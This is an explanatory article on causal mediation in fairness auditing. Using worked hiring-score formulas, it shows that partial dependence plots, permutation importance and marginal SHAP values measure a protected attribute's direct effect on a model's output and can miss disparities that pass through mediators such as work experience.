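# Direct and total effects in detecting bias with feature importance

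## Direct, indirect and total effects, and what feature importance is

Feature importance measures rate how much each input matters to a predictive model. Auditors looking for discrimination often start by checking how high a protected attribute ranks (a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law restricts discrimination or people judge it wrong). The attribute can rank low even when the model scores the groups very differently. Suppose an employer scores job applicants with a formula that uses years of work experience and sex. Experience ranks far above sex, which has an importance close to zero, and switching the sex on any single application changes the score by only two points. Yet men average 80 points and women 66.

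Both findings are correct. The two points are the direct effect of sex on the score, and the fourteen points are its total effect. The usual importance measures track the direct effect. Distinguishing these effects requires some terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies causes rather than correlations.

### Inputs, importance and causal graphs

A predictive model is a function that takes recorded facts about a person, called inputs or features, and returns a number, such as a score or a predicted salary. Developers usually fit it to past cases so that its output is close to a real outcome Y, such as job performance. Let A be the protected attribute, M another feature that A influences, and f(a, m) the model's output for inputs a and m.

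"Importance" can mean several things. *Null importance* (2026), a framework paper on the subject, lists five ways a feature can be relevant: it may be associated with the outcome, carry information beyond the other variables, improve the predictions, change the fitted function, or have a causal effect. A feature can be relevant in one of these ways but not another. For example, two features that duplicate each other can both be strongly associated with the outcome, though neither adds any information once the other is known.

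Software packages offer many measures of feature importance. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across records and measures how much the prediction error grows. Leave-one-covariate-out importance refits the model without the feature and compares the errors. Attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, divide a model's output or performance among its features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, cautions that a feature's importance does not imply that the feature causally affects the outcome, and that the estimate can change depending on which correlated or redundant predictors are also in the model.

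Causal claims also need a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In the hiring example, arrows run from sex to experience, from sex to the score, and from experience to the score. The first arrow might exist because women take more career breaks or because past employers turned more of them away. Experience is a mediator because sex influences it and it influences the score.

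A confounder is a variable that influences two others and so creates an association between them even if neither affects the other. For example, the town where people grew up might affect both how much experience they gather and how well they later do the job. Experience and performance would then be associated even if experience didn't improve performance. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, argue that analysts can often assume nothing confounds the protected attribute, since people usually have it from birth and little can come before it. This argument is weaker for religion and disability than for sex, because people can acquire a religion or disability later.

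The last term, intervention, means setting a variable from outside and letting everything downstream respond. Asking how the same applicants would have scored had they all been men is asking about an intervention, whereas comparing the men and women in a file of applications is only observation. All four effects below are comparisons between interventions.

### The four effects

A = 0 is the baseline and A = 1 is the changed value. M₀ is the experience a person would have under A = 0, and M₁ is the experience the same person would have under A = 1. Nobody observes both for the same person. E[ ] denotes the average over the population.

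The total effect is the change in output when A changes and the mediator is free to respond:

TE = E[f(1, M₁)] − E[f(0, M₀)]

The controlled direct effect is the change in output when A changes and the analyst holds the mediator at a chosen value m, the same for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[f(1, m)] − E[f(0, m)]

The natural direct effect also changes A, but leaves each person's mediator where it would be under the baseline:

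NDE = E[f(1, M₀)] − E[f(0, M₀)]

The natural indirect effect does the opposite. A stays at the baseline, and each person's mediator moves to the value it would take under the other value of A:

NIE = E[f(0, M₁)] − E[f(0, M₀)]

These definitions come from epidemiology. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2015), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, the biostatistician James Robins was studying what are now called controlled direct effects in 1986. Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced the natural direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, calling it the "pure direct effect". In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl renamed it, tied direct and indirect effects to routes through a causal graph, and extended the idea to path-specific effects, which a chosen set of routes carries. Older work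 on linear models did not need to distinguish the two direct effects because, as Richardson and Rotnitzky note, they are equal in those models.

Outside linear models, the natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives them a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and at that level of aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is held at a positive dose, because the drug then works. The controlled effect suits an analyst who plans to prescribe one level of the mediator for everyone, while the natural effect suits one who wants to take the mediator as people actually have it.

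There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the mediator M fixed blocks the indirect path, but the direct arrow from A to the output has no variable on it that we could hold fixed. The indirect effect is therefore defined by keeping A at one value and setting M to the level it would have if A took the other value.

Pearl illustrated the natural direct and indirect effects with sex discrimination in hiring, using men as the baseline. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications.

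Whether an effect counts as direct depends on the list of mediators. Di Stefano and colleagues point out that the controlled direct effect includes any influence that passes through a variable missing from the data. Suppose applicants' sex affects which schools they attended, and schools affect job performance. If nobody recorded the schools, their part in the effect of sex on performance counts as direct. Adding a column for schools makes the same influence indirect, even though the causal relationships haven't changed.

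### A hiring score, worked through

Half the applicants are women (A = 1) and half are men (A = 0). Experience averages 10 years for men and 6 years for women, with a standard deviation of 2 years within each group. Nothing confounds sex with experience, so the women's average of 6 years is also the average that the men would have had as women. The score is

f = 50 + 3M − 2A

At experience level m, a woman scores 50 + 3m − 2 and a man scores 50 + 3m, so the controlled direct effect is −2 for every m. The natural direct effect is also −2, because men average 50 + 3 × 10 = 80 and would average 78 if their sex were switched but their experience stayed the same.

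The indirect effect is how much the men's average would change if they had the women's experience but were still men. It would fall from 80 to 50 + 3 × 6 = 68, so the indirect effect is −12 points. The total effect is the change when both sex and experience are set to the women's values. The average then falls from 80 to 66, so the total effect is −14. In this example, the total effect equals the sum of the direct effect (−2) and the indirect effect (−12).

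So six sevenths of the gap runs through experience. An importance ranking would still put sex near the bottom, because across all applicants the term 3M has a variance of 72 and the term −2A has a variance of 1. But half of the variance in experience comes from the difference between men and women. Scores have a standard deviation of 6 points within each sex, so the 14-point gap is more than two standard deviations. If experience follows a bell curve within each sex, only about one woman in a hundred outscores the average man.

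Di Stefano and colleagues cite a real case with the same structure, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Women had a lower admission rate overall, but the difference disappeared once analysts took account of the department each person applied to, because women had applied to the more competitive ones. The choice of department was a mediator. The fairness criterion they propose removes only the controlled direct effect, so a model could satisfy it and still reproduce all of a gap like this one. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the mediator is a legitimate ground for the decision, which we can't determine from an effect formula.

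The total effect is also not enough on its own. The standard example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk too. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in a paper also titled *Direct and Indirect Effects*, consider the extreme case in which the two influences cancel exactly and the total effect is zero. The same can happen with a hiring score. If +12A replaces −2A in the formula, the bonus for women exactly offsets their shorter experience. The direct effect is +12, the indirect effect is −12, and men and women both average 80. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would miss that the formula gives a woman 12 points more than a man with an identical record.

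### When the parts do not add up

The additive score is a convenient special case. Suppose the formula instead credits women with less for each year they have worked:

f = 50 + 3M − 0.5AM

A year of experience is now worth 3 points to a man and 2.5 to a woman. Sex and experience interact, so the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The controlled direct effect of sex is −0.5m, which is zero for an applicant without experience, −3 at 6 years and −5 at 10 years. A definition of direct discrimination has to allow for this variation. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz and colleagues (2022) count an unfair influence of the protected attribute as direct discrimination if the controlled direct effect differs from zero at any setting of the other features. Testing only applicants without experience therefore could not show that this formula is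 free of direct discrimination.

The natural effects do reduce to single numbers, because they average over the experience that people have. All of them come from four averages, one for each pairing of a sex with a level of experience:

| Quantity | 50 + 3M − 2A | 50 + 3M − 0.5AM |
|---|---|---|
| E[f(0, M₀)]: men, men's experience | 80 | 80 |
| E[f(1, M₀)]: women, men's experience | 78 | 75 |
| E[f(0, M₁)]: men, women's experience | 68 | 68 |
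| E[f(1, M₁)]: women, women's experience | 66 | 65 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | −2 | −0.5m |
| Natural direct effect | −2 | −5 |
| Natural indirect effect | −12 | −12 |
| Total effect | −14 | −15 |

In the right-hand column, the direct effect of −5 and the indirect effect of −12 add up to −17, but the total effect is −15. The natural direct effect applies women's penalty of half a point per year to men's 10 years of experience, which gives −5. Women actually have 6 years, so the formula subtracts only 3 points from their scores. The indirect effect counts their four fewer years at the men's rate, so it leaves out the 2 points of penalty (4 × 0.5) that they avoid by having less experience.

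Pearl shows that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, here from women to men. That indirect effect keeps the applicants women and increases their experience from 6 years to 10, which raises their average from 65 to 75, a gain of 10. The total effect is therefore −5 − (+10) = −15. The identity works because the two steps meet at 75, the average for women with 10 years of experience. Changing sex lowers the average from 80 to 75, and changing experience then lowers it from 75 to 65, so together the steps lead from the men's actual average to the women's. Adding the ordinary indirect effect fails because that effect also starts from 80, the men's average.

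In a linear model without interaction, the distinction disappears because reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect. For the first score, the reverse indirect effect is +12, so the total effect is −2 − 12 = −14, as before.

Changing experience first (80 to 68) and then sex (68 to 65) is equally valid, and splits the total into −12 for experience and −3 for sex. The 2 points by which the two splits differ belong to sex and experience jointly. Experience accounts for 10 of the 15 points, or two thirds, if sex is changed first, and 12 of 15, or four fifths, if experience is changed first. An audit that reports a percentage should therefore also state the order. Robins and Greenland called the effect that completes the sum after the natural direct effect the "total indirect effect", which is −10 in this example.

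Interaction can produce a much larger discrepancy than this. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, a mediation study of pandemic deaths, repeats an example by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act together against the disease. The direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the protein, and the indirect effect is zero because the protein is useless without the drug. Patients who take the drug still recover. A model that combines a protected attribute with a feature the attribute influences could behave the same way, and separate checks of the direct and indirect effects would then find no effect.

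### The model's output and the real outcome

The effect of sex on a score can differ, in either direction, from its effect on what the score is meant to predict. If job performance depends on experience alone, the 2-point penalty in the first formula does not correspond to any direct effect of sex on performance. If instead women learn as much in 6 years as men do in 10, the sexes perform equally well on average, so the total effect of sex on performance is zero, but its total effect on the score is still −14.

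*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) separates the questions by giving the prediction its own place in the causal graph, with the model as the equation that produces it. The analyst then has to assume causal relations only among the features, and can leave out the real outcome. The paper's opening example shows how much effects on the prediction can differ from effects on the outcome. In simulated data, school funding rises with the cube of parental income, and a graduate's salary equals funding minus the square of parental income, plus noise. The direct effect of income on salary is therefore negative throughout. But when a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was trained on these data, its predicted salary rose with income when funding was held fixed, probably because income and funding rise together so closely that the forest could use one in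 place of the other. A linear model fitted to the same data had a curved total dependence on income, because funding is itself a curved function of income.

The two questions also differ in how much an analyst must assume. An auditor with access to a model can feed it any combination of inputs, including men's records with the sex switched. That gives the natural direct effect on the output by simple arithmetic. The indirect effect needs one more thing, the distribution of experience under the other value of A. If nothing confounds sex with experience, the women's records supply it:

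NIE = Σₘ f(0, m) × [P(m | A = 1) − P(m | A = 0)]

The auditor applies the men's version of the formula to women's experience and to men's experience, and takes the difference. If there is confounding, the records are no longer enough, and the auditor needs a causal model of how experience responds to sex.

With a real outcome, nobody can observe the same person again under a different value of A. Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for the mediator, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer, and that even a trial that randomises the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Natural effects require the outcome under one value of A with the mediator value from the other, a combination that no experiment produces. Pearl got around this with an assumption about how the two hypothetical situations relate, but Richardson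 and Rotnitzky object that no randomised experiment could test it, even in principle. The dispute matters little for the hiring score, because f is a known function with no hidden part, but it applies fully when an analyst asks why women earn less or why patients of one race die more often.

Feature importance measures neither the direct nor the total effect of a feature on the real outcome. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate how manipulating each feature would change the outcome, then compares those estimates with importance scores from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models. In one of its examples, a feature has low importance, but manipulating it would have a large effect on the outcome. Mediation can produce this mismatch. If a feature affects the outcome mainly through a second feature, a model that has the second can predict well with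 little use of the first.

Importance scores can still be useful. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), which proposes one such measure, warns against reading causal effects into a model fitted to observational data, but defends looking for the features with the largest direct effects on the model's function. It suggests, among other uses, a follow-up study of whether other variables causally influence those features. In the hiring example, that study would start with experience, the top-ranked feature, and would find that sex influences it.

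## Why an attribution to one feature measures its direct effect

Partial dependence plots, permutation importance and marginal Shapley values (the common form of SHAP) all work by feeding altered records to a model and measuring how its output changes. When they alter the protected attribute A, they leave the mediator M unchanged. For example, if A is sex and M is years of experience, the record of a woman with 6 years of experience becomes that of a man with 6 years, even if she would have had 10 years as a man. The comparison therefore measures only A's direct effect on the output, and any effect A has through M is included in the attribution to M.

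We can check this for each method using the two hiring scores from the previous section. The first is 50 + 3M − 2A. The second is 50 + 3M − 0.5AM, so its penalty for women grows with experience. Experience averages 10 years for men, 6 for women and 8 overall.

### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows a model's average output as one feature varies. To find the height of the curve at A = a, the analyst takes every record in the data, overwrites A with a, leaves everything else alone, runs the model and averages the results:

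PD(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(a, mᵢ)

Here n is the number of records and mᵢ is the experience recorded for person i. Without the averaging, each person has a separate curve, and together these curves form an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot.

Since sex has only two values in this example, the plot has two points, and the difference between them is

PD(1) − PD(0) = (1/n) Σᵢ [f(1, mᵢ) − f(0, mᵢ)]

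Each term in the sum is the controlled direct effect at the experience level mᵢ, so the partial dependence contrast is the average of these effects over everyone's recorded mediators. The contrast is −2 for the first score, because the penalty is the same for everybody, and −0.5 × 8 = −4 for the second.

The natural direct effect of the second score is −5, the penalty at the men's average experience. At the women's average, the penalty is −3. The partial dependence contrast is −4, halfway between the two, because half the applicants are women. If only a tenth were women, average experience would be 9.6 years and the contrast would be −4.8, even with the same formula.

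Hoshino (2020), in *Identification of causal direct-indirect effects without untestable assumptions*, defines this average for real outcomes and calls it the weighted controlled direct effect. Randomising both A and M in an experiment is enough to identify it, but not to identify a natural effect. The weighted effect depends on group sizes. In Hoshino's simulation, it was 0.64 when 1% of people had the exposure and 0.70 when half did, while the natural direct effect, averaged equally over the two possible baselines, was 0.70 in both cases. Lin, Guo and Gan (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment Sets for Nonparametric Estimation of Weighted Controlled Direct Effect*, consider the weighted effect especially relevant to fairness analysis because it isolates the direct effect from mediating pathways. An auditor who has the model can compute either effect, so the weighted effect's weaker assumptions matter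 less than its dependence on group sizes. Two employers that use the same formula can get different partial dependence contrasts if their applicant pools differ.

One advantage of the contrast over the natural direct effect is that the analyst can compute it without knowing whether A influences M or M influences A. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* argues that a direct effect shouldn't depend on the direction of that influence, but the natural direct effect does. If experience influenced A instead, as it conceivably could for an attribute that people acquire, changing A would leave everyone's experience unchanged, and the natural direct effect of the second formula would be −4 instead of −5.

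### Why some sources call the effect controlled and others natural

Zhao and Hastie (2019) write in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that an ICE plot essentially shows the controlled direct effect at many levels of the mediator. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Loftus and colleagues instead prove that a partial dependence plot with its individual curves is identical to a plot of natural direct dependence.

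Both descriptions are correct. For a man with 10 years of experience, f(1, 10) − f(0, 10) is a controlled direct effect because the analyst has fixed experience at 10. It is also his own natural direct effect because 10 years is the experience he actually has.

The two concepts differ when we average over people. Pearl's natural direct effect uses M₀ for everybody, whereas a partial dependence plot uses the experience in each person's record, which is M₀ for men and M₁ for women. Loftus and colleagues use "natural" to refer to the recorded values, so their theorem doesn't conflict with the difference between −4 and −5. An auditor who wants Pearl's version with men as the baseline can average the ICE curves over the men's records alone, which gives −5.

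*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that there is one controlled direct effect for each mediator value but only two natural direct effects. It uses "generalized direct effects" for the wider family in which the analyst holds the mediator at any relevant distribution. The partial dependence contrast belongs to this family, with the mediator held at its distribution in the whole population.

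The proof by Loftus and colleagues uses two interventions. The first sets A to a new value and lets every feature downstream of A respond. The second sets those downstream features back to their recorded values. This leaves the original record with only A changed, which is the same input the model receives for an ICE plot. Each person's ICE curve therefore matches their direct-effect curve, and the averages of the curves match too. The result holds for any model and any causal graph among the features, because the second intervention undoes every downstream change caused by the first. Its main limitation, which Loftus and colleagues acknowledge, is that it concerns the model's output and not necessarily the real outcome.

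For real outcomes, the analogous comparison is between members of different groups who have the same confounders and mediators. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) shows that the difference in their outcomes also equals a controlled direct effect under the causal graph it treats as standard for fairness problems.

### When the direct and total curves disagree

Loftus and colleagues compare partial dependence plots with total dependence plots, which use a causal model to let downstream features change in response to the plotted feature. One comparison uses the simulated salary data described earlier, in which parental income affects salaries partly through school funding. For the random forest, the partial dependence plot understates the total dependence. Loftus and colleagues warn that somebody who saw only this plot could conclude that predicted salary depends weakly on parental income, especially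 over the lower two thirds of the income range. The curve in the total dependence plot rises more steeply and is closer to the true total dependence. SHAP plots of the same model resemble the partial dependence plot, as do accumulated local effects plots, which add up the model's responses to small changes in a feature.

In the other comparison, the two curves slope in opposite directions. A neural network predicts the level of the protein p44/42 in human cells from the levels of other proteins and phospholipids. In the published causal graph for these data, the protein PKA influences several other inputs. When PKA increases, the predicted level of p44/42 falls if the other inputs stay fixed, but rises if the inputs downstream of PKA respond. The SHAP and accumulated local effects plots again agree with the partial dependence plot.

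So the partial dependence plot for a protected attribute can be wrong even about which group a model favours overall. Suppose the hiring formula gave women a 2-point bonus instead of a penalty. The plot would show an advantage for women, but they would still average 10 points less than men because they have less experience.

A partial dependence plot can show a total effect in some cases. Zhao and Hastie point out that its formula is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a rule for estimating causal effects from observational data. The rule predicts the outcome at a chosen value of one variable for each combination of the others, then averages over how common those combinations are. It is valid on two conditions:

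- None of the other variables is a descendant of the chosen one, meaning that the chosen variable influences none of them, directly or indirectly.
- The other variables block every back-door path, which is a route between the chosen variable and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the chosen variable. Such routes usually reflect a common cause.

If both conditions hold and the model predicts well, the plot estimates the total effect on the real outcome. The first condition is enough for the plot to show the total effect on the model's output. If no other input responds to A, changing A alone produces its whole effect on the output, even if there is confounding.

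Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution doesn't influence the other predictors, such as the proportion of industrial land. If those predictors also block the back-door paths, the partial dependence plot for pollution shows a total effect. In their plots, prices barely change with pollution until it is quite high, and then drop.

Distance from the city's employment centres fails the first condition, since location can influence the crime rate and other features of an area. In the raw data, houses farther out cost more, but the ICE plot, which holds the other features fixed, shows prices falling with distance. The effect is substantial only very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie interpret this to mean that people will pay to live near the centre, all else being equal, but that central areas have drawbacks.

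Protected attributes usually resemble distance more than pollution. Sex and race can influence education, work experience and income, so the first condition fails for any model that uses such features. Zhao and Hastie give a similar example with the fuel economy of American, European and Japanese cars, where the plotted feature, origin, comes before all the others. American cars travel the fewest miles per gallon, but their engines are also more than twice as large on average. With engine size and the other features held fixed, the ICE curves show only slight differences by origin. Zhao and Hastie get the total effect by simply comparing the three groups, because none of the other variables influences where a car was made. Likewise, if nothing confounds sex in the hiring example, the group averages of 80 and 66 give the total effect without an importance method.

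### Permutation importance

To compute the permutation importance of sex, the analyst shuffles the sex column and measures the increase in prediction error. The shuffle changes some men's labels to "woman" and some women's to "man", but every record keeps its original experience value. The model's output for a record stays the same unless the label changes, in which case it changes by plus or minus the controlled direct effect at that person's experience.

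Suppose the analyst measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Also suppose the model's errors average zero at every combination of inputs, so that the changes in output are unrelated to the errors that were already there. If p is the proportion of women, the increase in error is

PI(A) = p(1 − p) × {E[CDE(M)² | A = 0] + E[CDE(M)² | A = 1]}

The factor p(1 − p) is the proportion of records that belong to men and receive the label "woman", and also the proportion that belong to women and receive the label "man". When the direct gap is a constant δ, the formula reduces to 2p(1 − p)δ².

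For the first hiring score, the permutation importance of sex is 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2. Shuffling experience instead increases the squared error by 144. The ratio of 72 to 1 does not show that sex has a total effect of 14 points, because the method attributes every effect that passes through experience to experience.

The formula squares the direct penalty, so halving the penalty cuts the importance score to a quarter of its value. Squaring also removes the sign, so the score doesn't show which sex the model favours. Khan (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, finds a similar quadratic relationship between permutation-based importance and the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect of a treatment among people with the same other characteristics.

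Khan also warns that the permutation estimate is biased when predictors are highly correlated, because black-box models extrapolate poorly to rare combinations of inputs. In the hiring data, the shuffle turns men with 14 years of experience into women with 14 years, which is four standard deviations above the women's average. Such data would include almost no women like that, so a fitted model's output for them could be far from anything the data support. The same problem affects partial dependence plots and marginal Shapley values, which also combine one person's sex with another person's experience.

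### Marginal Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they give each of a person's features a share of the difference between that person's prediction and the average prediction. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The version called marginal Shapley values fills in the features not yet revealed with values from other people's records, chosen without regard to the features already revealed.

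With two features there are only two orders. For a person with inputs a and m, the value credited to A is

φ_A = ½ {E[f(a, M′)] − E[f(A′, M′)]} + ½ {f(a, m) − E[f(A′, m)]}

where A′ and M′ are the sex and experience in a randomly drawn record. The first pair of braces covers the order in which A comes first. It takes random records, replaces their sex with a and leaves their experience unchanged. The second covers the order in which A comes last. It takes the person's own record and compares their own sex with a randomly drawn one, at the same experience m. Both comparisons change A while M stays put, and φ_A is the average of the two.

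In the first hiring score, the term −2A equals −2 for a woman and averages −1 over all applicants. Both comparisons therefore give −1 for a woman and +1 for a man, so A's attribution differs by 2 points between women and men. The same calculation gives experience an attribution of 3(m − 8) points, which averages +6 for men and −6 for women, a gap of 12 points.

A person's Shapley values always add up to their prediction minus the average prediction, so the gaps between men and women in the average attributions of sex and experience add up to the full 14 points. Of these, 12 are in the experience column. An auditor can recover the total effect by comparing the average attribution of every feature between the sexes, not just the attribution of sex. The gap for experience equals the indirect effect only if nothing confounds sex and experience, which the auditor can't establish from SHAP values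 alone.

With the second score, the gap in A's attribution is −4 and the gap in M's is −11. The −4 matches the partial dependence contrast, but only because there are as many women as men. For two features, the gap in A's attribution is

½ {E[CDE(M) | A = 0] + E[CDE(M) | A = 1]}

which here is half of −5 plus half of −3. Men's and women's experience get equal weight regardless of how many applicants belong to each sex. If a tenth of applicants were women, the partial dependence contrast would move to −4.8 but the Shapley gap would stay at −4. It equals the version of the natural direct effect that Hoshino averages equally over the two baselines.

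With more features, there are more orders to average over, but the other features still never respond to the one that changes. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) shows this by splitting each step into two parts. The direct part is the change in output when a feature takes its value and the distribution of the unrevealed features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response. Marginal Shapley values use the same distribution throughout, so their indirect part is always zero.

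In one example, the season influences the temperature, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Marginal Shapley values are zero for the season. They are also the same for a 13 °C day in autumn and a 13 °C day in winter, although in this example that temperature is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

*Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) reports an empirical version of the same result. Swapping one feature's values while leaving the others unchanged gave importance scores very similar to SHAP's. According to the paper, calling a feature biased on the basis of such a test can be misleading.

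### How group size changes the score

SHAP software commonly ranks features by their mean absolute attribution, the average of |φ| across everybody. For a protected attribute with two values, this average depends heavily on the size of the minority.

Suppose the model is additive, the direct gap between the groups is δ, and a share p of people belong to the minority. Each member of the minority gets an attribution of (1 − p)δ, and each member of the majority gets −pδ. The mean absolute attribution is therefore

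p × (1 − p)|δ| + (1 − p) × p|δ| = 2p(1 − p)|δ|

If a model subtracts 10 points from each member of a 7.5% minority, their attribution is −9.25 and everyone else's is +0.75. The mean absolute attribution is 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 × 10, or about 1.4. For the same penalty, the mean would be 5 if the groups were equally large, and 0.2 if the minority were 1% of the population.

The 10 points are entirely a direct effect, so mediation does not cause this understatement. An auditor can avoid it by comparing the two groups' average attributions, which differ by the full 10 points (−9.25 − 0.75 = −10). Permutation importance has the same factor of 2p(1 − p), so it also shrinks when the minority is small.

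In *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), SHAP assigns race 0.8 percentage points of mortgage denials, less than the estimated direct effect of 1.9 points. The paper attributes the difference to the mediators, but group size could contribute to it.

### The case for describing the function as it is

Some researchers think it is correct to omit indirect effects. Heskes and colleagues report an argument by Janzing and others that an algorithm's inputs are distinct from the real-world features they record. If someone edits the sex on an application form, the years of experience on the form don't change. Intervening on one input therefore doesn't change the others, and Shapley values based on such interventions reduce to marginal Shapley values. This is why marginal SHAP is also called "interventional SHAP", a name that can mislead readers who expect it to include the effects of intervening on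 a person's actual circumstances.

On this view, an explanation should describe the function as it is. The formula 50 + 3M − 2A subtracts 2 points for being a woman and gives a lower score to anyone with less experience, whatever the reason. Direct attributions also require no causal graph, so two auditors who disagree about why women have less experience will still compute the same numbers. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, recommends tools like SHAP for explaining what a model is doing, but warns against using them to decide which features to manipulate in order to change real outcomes.

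Heskes and colleagues object that marginal Shapley values leave out root causes whose effects are mostly indirect, such as genetic markers, and that people don't usually explain things this way. They prefer to account for the causal relationships between the real features.

Janzing and others argue convincingly that an attribution to one feature measures its direct effect. Here, the 2 points correctly measure how differently the employer's formula treats men and women with identical records. But it does not follow that a small attribution means a small disparity. An auditor who wants to know how much lower women score because they are women needs the total effect, which is 14 points.

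### What a zero can establish

*Null importance* examines what an attribution of exactly zero implies under each method. If the function never uses A, then the partial dependence plot for A is flat, and A's permutation importance and marginal Shapley values are zero. But a flat partial dependence plot or Shapley values of zero don't prove that the function never uses A, because positive and negative effects can cancel when these methods average them.

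The paper's example is a model that multiplies two independent features, the second of which averages zero. The partial dependence plot for the first feature is flat even though the output depends on it. A hiring score can have the same problem:

f = 50 + 3M + 0.5A(M − 8)

Under this formula, women with more than 8 years of experience score higher than men with the same experience, and women with less score lower. A woman with 10 years gets 1 point more than a comparable man, and a woman with 6 years gets 1 point less. Since applicants average 8 years, the partial dependence contrast is zero.

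The Shapley value of sex is also zero for a woman with 6 years of experience, even though she loses a point because of her sex. When sex comes first in the order, the calculation uses other people's experience and gives +0.5. When sex comes last, it uses her own experience and gives −0.5, which cancels the +0.5.

The table gives the results for all three formulas. The mean absolute value in the last column is calculated by assuming that experience follows a bell curve within each sex.

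| Measure for sex | 50 + 3M − 2A | 50 + 3M − 0.5AM | 50 + 3M + 0.5A(M − 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence contrast | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Gap in average Shapley value | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 1 | 2 | about 0.2 |
| Permutation importance (squared points) | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Total effect | −14 | −15 | −13 |

Permutation importance isn't zero for the third formula, because squared changes can't cancel. The ICE plot would also show the dependence on sex, since some people's curves slope up and others slope down. An auditor who finds a flat partial dependence plot should look at the individual curves before concluding that the model ignores the attribute.

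A feature can have a total effect even if a function ignores it. In another example from *Null importance*, X determines M, and M determines Y. Once M is known, X adds no information about Y, but changing X still changes Y through M.

The paper's simulations include two three-feature chains of this kind. Only the last feature in each chain directly affects the response. The researchers gave most of the methods the true response function, which does not depend on the earlier features. Permutation importance and partial dependence must therefore give those features a score of zero, even though intervening on them would change the outcome. SAGE, a Shapley method that scores features by how much they improve predictive performance, assigned importance to the earlier features. This is because they help predict the response whenever the later features in their chain are missing, and SAGE averages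 over such cases.

*Null importance* also matches definitions of fairness to different kinds of zero importance. Demographic parity requires the score to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar scores, which the paper takes to mean that the function must not respond to the attribute near a given person. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the score, either directly or through mediators. A zero from a partial dependence plot, permutation importance or marginal SHAP is evidence about how the function responds to A, so it can't establish demographic parity or counterfactual fairness. If the employer deleted the term −2A from the first formula, all three methods would give sex zero importance, but women would still average 12 points less than men.

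## How bias passes through other features when the protected attribute shows no importance

Developers who want a model to ignore a protected attribute usually drop it from the data and retrain the model on the remaining features. In the hiring example, a gap of 12 points remains if the employer only deletes the term −2A. Retraining raises the weight on experience from 3 to 3.25, so the gap is 13 points, even though sex again has zero importance.

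Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for leaving the protected attribute out of a model. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes this approach as ineffective because other features also encode the attribute. A name on a CV can reveal someone's sex, and so can a combination of features, such as a browsing history.

### Retraining without the attribute

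Suppose managers used to rate applicants by the formula 50 + 3M − 2A, and the employer fits a linear model to their ratings. A model with both experience and sex as inputs recovers the formula. A model without sex has to predict the ratings from experience alone. Women have less experience on average, so applicants with little experience are more likely to have received the 2-point penalty. As a result, the fitted weight on experience rises above 3.

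Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the size of the increase, which statisticians call omitted variable bias:

Δ = β × Cov(M, A) / Var(M)

Here β, the weight on A in the full model, is −2. Half the applicants are women, and they have 4 fewer years of experience on average than the men, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−4) = −1. The variance of experience is 8, of which 4 comes from differences within each sex and 4 from the difference between the sexes. The increase is therefore −2 × (−1) / 8 = 0.25. The fitted line still passes through the averages of 8 years and 73 points, so its intercept is 73 − 3.25 × 8 = 47.

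| Model | Formula | Men's average | Women's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted with sex | 50 + 3M − 2A | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Retrained without sex | 47 + 3.25M | 79.5 | 66.5 | 13 |
| Fitted with sex, then sex averaged out | 49 + 3M | 79 | 67 | 12 |

When the model included sex, experience already accounted for 3 × 4 = 12 points of the gap. With sex removed, each year of experience adds an extra 0.25 points, so experience now also accounts for 0.25 × 4 = 1 point of the direct penalty. The other point of the penalty is no longer part of the gap.

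The proportion of the direct penalty that remains is the squared correlation between M and A, which is 0.5 here. In a linear model with several remaining features, this proportion is the R² from regressing A on all of them, or the share of A's variance they jointly explain. Adding features can't lower this R², so a model with hundreds of inputs may reproduce nearly the whole penalty even if no single input is closely related to sex.

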